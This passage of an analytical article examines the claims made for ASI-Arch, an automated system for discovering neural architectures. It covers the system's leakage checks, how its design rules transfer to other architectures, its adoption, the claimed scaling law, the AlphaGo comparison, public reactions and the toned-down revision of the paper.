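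The revision describes a more direct check at 340 million parameters, which changes the later tokens in a text and tests whether the network's internal values at earlier positions change. In a correct design they can't. The check can detect a leak of any size if it covers the positions where the leak occurs. The revision doesn't report how many designs failed, or whether the check was run during the original search or afterwards. If all 105 designs passed, as the revision's account of this stage implies, leakage is an unlikely explanation for their results.

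### Do the ideas work elsewhere?

In the revision, Xu and colleagues also tested whether the search's lessons apply to other architecture families. The system summarised the successful DeltaNet variants as design rules, mostly about routing, gating and keeping training stable, and used them to modify three human designs at 340 million parameters. GLA, an older gated form of linear attention, improved by 2.05 points on average. Mamba2 improved by 0.35 and HGRN2, a recurrent network, by 0.14.

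The improvement in GLA looks real. The modified version did better on seven of eight benchmarks, and its perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 30.83 to 27.48. But GLA started well behind the others, and the rules helped it catch up. Its new score of 47.60 is still slightly below those of the unmodified HGRN2 (47.67) and Mamba2 (47.84). The gains for the two stronger designs are small enough to be due to chance, especially since the authors report one selected candidate for each family from the several that the system produced. HGRN2's perplexity improved on Wikipedia but got worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

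### Has anyone used the designs?

No released language model appears to use an ASI-Arch design. The changelog of the LLM Architecture Gallery (2026), a catalogue of published models, runs to 17 November 2026 and lists none. *Building AI Research Teams* cites ASI-Arch, but its baselines are Gated DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet-2 and Kimi Delta Attention, all designed by people.

Human-designed relatives of DeltaNet have spread much faster. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear both adopted forms of Gated DeltaNet, according to *Beyond Standard LLMs*, an overview of alternatives to the usual transformer. Kimi Linear came out in October 2025, less than a year after the Gated DeltaNet paper. The later Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of ordinary attention, according to *Foundation Model Engineering*. Kimi Linear uses the same ratio with its own refinement, Kimi Delta Attention.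 Its developers report up to six times faster text generation with a million tokens of context. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the catalogue added in November 2026, still uses Kimi Delta Attention.

Lack of adoption is only modest evidence against the designs. Linear attention is still a minority choice. In the LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 65 of 101 models use grouped-query attention or a close relative, which are more efficient forms of ordinary attention. Companies also have little reason to risk a large training run on a design tested only up to 1.3 billion parameters. The designs' higher memory use and lack of fast code are further obstacles.

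GAIR's later work doesn't add evidence for these designs. *ASI-Evolve* gives the same final scores for them as the revision, and its new results are in other areas. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues had the system write rules for cleaning training text, then trained 3-billion-parameter models on the cleaned data. The average score over 18 benchmarks was 3.96 points higher than with the original data and 1.71 points higher than with the best other dataset they tested. The gain was largest on knowledge tests.

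In another, the system designed algorithms for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. The best one raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AMC32, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 67.5 to 80. The system also produced a new network that predicts which drugs act on which proteins. On cases unlike its training data, this network improved by 6.94 points on AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks true matches above false ones.

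## Is there a scaling law for discovery, and was the framing hype?

The first version of the paper also claimed that discoveries grow predictably with computing power. That would matter even if each design were only slightly better than its predecessors, because a laboratory could then predict how much computing power further progress would require. Xu lists this result on the project page as the "First scaling law for automated scientific breakthroughs".

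### The straight line

The evidence for a scaling law is a single graph. In the first version of the paper, it plots the running total of state-of-the-art designs against computing hours, and the total rises in a nearly straight line. In the revision, Xu and colleagues plot the total against the number of experiments and again call the growth "near-linear". The change of axis probably makes little difference, because each small training run took roughly the same amount of computing.

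If every experiment in a search has the same probability p of success, n experiments give N = pn successes on average, so a plot of total successes against experiments is roughly a straight line. Here p is 106/1,773, or about 6%. The number of sixes in a series of dice throws also grows in a straight line, although later throws are no more likely to give a six than earlier ones.

A system that learned from its results should succeed more often as it went on. If p rose steadily from 3% to 9%, the total would still be 106, but about 40 successes would come in the first half of the search and 66 in the second, so the curve would bend upwards. If p fell from 9% to 3% because good ideas were running out, the curve would flatten. The line could also stay straight if both effects were present and cancelled out. Since chance moves the count in each half by about seven, 106 successes are enough to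 rule out a large change in p but not a small one.

The line also depends on how many designs the authors retrained at 340 million parameters, since only those could count as state of the art. Most of the 1,350 designs that passed the first screening never reached this stage. Retraining all 1,350 would have given 945 successes at the revision's success rate of 70%, or about 360 at the first version's lower rate. Both totals are probably too high if the authors retrained the most promising designs first, but they show how much the slope depends on the number of designs retrained. Retraining designs at a steady pace would also help to make the line steady.

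### More designs or better designs?

The number of designs above a fixed bar is a poor measure of how good the best one is. Suppose each experiment were a random draw from a normal distribution, and a design counted as state of the art if it landed in the top 6%. A search of 1,773 draws would give about 106 successes, and twice as many draws would give about 212. But the best draw would rise only from about 3.4 standard deviations above the average to about 3.6. The usual approximation for the best of n draws, √(2 ln n), is somewhat too high at this size (3.87 and 4.04), but it grows just as slowly. Raising the best draw by one full standard deviation would take about 60 times as many draws. For ASI-Arch, that would be 1.2 million GPU hours instead of 20,000.

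The scaling laws that developers use to plan language models measure quality. In their simplest form, the loss falls as a power of the computing power C:

L = aC⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b come from experiments. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 11%. Researchers fit such laws across several orders of magnitude and use them to predict a larger model's performance before training it. A comparable law for architecture discovery would predict the loss of the best design from the size of the search. ASI-Arch's graph comes from one search and predicts only how many designs will beat a fixed baseline.

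The authors' best reply is that the search kept finding successful designs. In the revision they report "no saturation in sight" after 1,773 experiments, and the raw scores of the 50 leading designs kept improving. A steady success rate over such a long search is a real result, because a search can easily stop finding new designs or repeat itself. The improvement in the top 50 is weaker evidence, since their average rises in any long search. With the random draws above, it would rise from 2.0 standard deviations above the mean after 900 draws to 2.3 after 1,773, without any learning.

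Of the later successful designs, 78% built on work from before experiment 900, which the authors interpret as successful reuse of good early work. But parents come from the current top ten, so if later designs tended to score better, they would replace the early ones there. If quality did not change, a top-ten design would be equally likely to come from any point in the search so far. The share of parents from the first 900 experiments would then start at 100% and fall to 51% by the end, averaging about 70%. The actual 78% is slightly higher, but it is based on only about 50 designs, so the difference could be chance. By this measure, the system was not getting better at design in the second half of the search.

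### Does more searching keep paying off?

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tracked the best result directly. They had language models propose ideas, turn them into code and use the results to propose more, over ten rounds. One task was to train a small language model to a given loss as fast as possible, and the other was to improve a reinforcement-learning method for teaching mathematics to a model. Results on both tasks kept improving over the rounds with Claude Opus 4.5, but soon stopped improving with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Sonnet still found the best recipe on the mathematics task, in round 2, which raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%.

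The benefit of a longer search therefore seems to depend on the model. This is a problem for a general law of discovery based on one search with o3 and GPT-4.1.

The same experiments do support ASI-Arch's basic method. On the language-model task, Si and colleagues had GPT-5 propose up to 240 ideas, either independently or while learning from earlier results, and the search that learned from results did clearly better. This comparison separates the effect of learning from that of simply trying more ideas, and a similar one for ASI-Arch would be more informative than the straight line.

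Si and colleagues also found that ideas can improve on average without the best ones improving. They trained another model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for ideas that worked. On the mathematics task, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, with failed ideas counted as zero, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. On the language-model task, the model settled on two simple changes, which made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 near the end. A graph of the ideas that passed a low threshold might have looked like steady discovery.

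How a search is organised also matters. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, sixteen agents with different scientific backgrounds found their best design in round 68 of 80. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, the best design came in round 22, and the remaining 58 rounds produced nothing better. The comparison uses one run of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference.

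ASI-Arch's own short runs also improved unevenly. The first rerun stalled early and improved again only near the end. The run with the AI-compiled literature base improved until result 80 but not over the last 40 results.

### Was it like Move 37?

The comparison with AlphaGo is about the kind of designs ASI-Arch found. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play in that position. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the probability of a human choosing the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

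The first version likened the new designs to this move, claiming that they revealed principles people had missed. The paper's own analysis suggests otherwise, since the successful designs mostly recombined familiar gates and convolutions. In the revision, Xu and colleagues write that this "mirrors human scientific practice" and defend the low share of original ideas as "exactly the behavior one would want" in such a specialised field. That is a sensible view of engineering, but it hardly fits the claim that the designs go beyond human intuition.

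A design made of familiar parts can still be surprising. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a standard type of move in an unexpected place. It became famous because experts misjudged it and the game proved them wrong. Nothing similar has happened with the ASI-Arch finalists. They add local filters and gates to DeltaNet, which already contained short convolutions, and a specialist would recognise the reasons for doing so.

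Si and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, without access to a literature search, suggested mixing the previous two or three tokens into the current one before each attention layer. The idea closely resembled the "canon layer", which a human researcher had recently published. They see such cases as a sign that language models could help with frontier research, and also suggest that the models often arrive at the same ideas as people.

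### Was it first, and was it superintelligent?

In June 2025, a month before ASI-Arch, Junyan Cheng, Peter Clark and Kyle Richardson introduced Genesys, a system in which language-model agents also designed, programmed and tested new architectures. Its agents search the literature, propose a design, write the code one unit at a time and test the result in stages. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes Genesys as a simulation of the research lifecycle that uses genetic programming, a method that improves programs by altering and recombining them. Genesys verified 1,062 new designs, many of them competitive with human ones.

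Both versions of the ASI-Arch paper cite Genesys. ASI-Arch applied the approach specifically to linear attention and counted how many designs beat particular baselines. But the claim to be the first superintelligence for AI research requires ASI-Arch to have crossed some threshold that Genesys had not, and the results don't show one. The best finalist scores less than a point above Mamba2 and needs more memory.

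Speed is the best argument for the word "superintelligence". A cluster of 100 graphics processors could run the whole search in just over eight days, while the authors say experts need months for a single architecture. But this comparison counts every variant that beats DeltaNet at 340 million parameters as a separate advance. Human researchers don't usually publish each such variant separately, and they would have far more architectures to count if they did.

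The experiments by Si and colleagues, which used newer models than ASI-Arch had, allow a more direct comparison with people. On the mathematics task, the automated search scored 69.4%, slightly better than the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford graduate course. On the language-model task, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took under 2.1 minutes. The comparison was unequal because that entry built on a long series of improvements by many people, but the search was still far from the best human work even after beating its baseline by a wide margin.

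### How did people react?

The reaction was quick and divided. Person, a pseudonymous user who started a LessWrong discussion of the paper, wrote that it was spreading on Twitter mostly because of its boastful title and abstract, and that good analysis was hard to find. One commenter dismissed the results as random variation among many similar designs. Another thought it was too early to judge and planned to look more closely, since several tempting papers on architecture search had appeared in recent months.

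On Hacker News, the user who posted Liu and colleagues' paper thought it might rival "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, if others could reproduce the results. A more measured supporter was not surprised that the method worked, since every experiment runs on a computer and the system can test ideas without collecting data from the physical world.

Others objected to the self-promotion. One commenter argued that if the work were a breakthrough on AlphaGo's level, somebody else would have made the comparison. Another said the paper looked like a publicity stunt. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they don't show whether the designs work.

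The technical objections were more useful. One commenter worried about overfitting, since the system used test results to guide thousands of attempts. Another asked whether the designs that did best in small models would also do best in large ones. The revision added new benchmarks and larger models, which only partly address these concerns.

*A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, the rejected LessWrong post, is harsher about the framing than about the system. Its author compares calling a single search curve a law to calling one hill a mountain range, and describes the winning designs as Swiss army knives of gates and routes, but praises the engineering, especially the agents' ability to repair their own code. LessWrong's doubts about the post's quality are a reason to give it little weight as an authority, but anyone can check its point about the straight line.

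Nearly all of this criticism is pseudonymous, and no peer review of either version appears to be public. Named researchers have mostly treated ASI-Arch as ordinary related work. Si and colleagues list it alongside Genesys as a project that uses language models to propose and test architectures. *Building AI Research Teams* mentions in one sentence that ASI-Arch "reports that discoveries grow with compute", without calling this a law.

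### What changed in the revision?

The authors have since dropped their most ambitious language:

| Subject | First version (2025) | Revision (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* | *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* |
| The system | "first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" | "a system for AI-driven AI research" |
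| More computing power | "first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery" | "near-linear" growth in discoveries |
| Break with older methods | "paradigm shift" | "paradigm shift" |

"AlphaGo", "superintelligence" and "scaling law" no longer appear in the title, abstract or conclusion. Xu and colleagues had already adopted this milder tone in *ASI-Evolve* in March 2026, calling their results "a promising step" and "early evidence". They still claimed the first single framework that makes discoveries in data, architectures and learning algorithms, but this claim was narrower and qualified with "to our knowledge".

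The revision drops the word "law" but keeps some strong claims. Its conclusion still says that the system works "without human intervention", and the caption of its graph still draws an inference from the straight line, saying that the trend "confirms that breakthroughs grow steadily with compute". The revision gives no reason for the new wording, so it is unclear whether the criticism influenced it.

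Later work makes a stronger case that AI can contribute to this kind of research. In October 2026, *Building AI Research Teams* described agents running on GPT-6 Astra that found Context-First DeltaNet in 80 rounds. At 1.3 billion parameters and with equal training compute, it outperformed the human-designed Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category tested, scoring 54.53% against 52.65% on common-sense reasoning. But this success came from a much newer model, a different way of organising the search and a different design, so it isn't evidence for the quality of ASI-Arch's designs or for a scaling law based on its 2025 count of successes.
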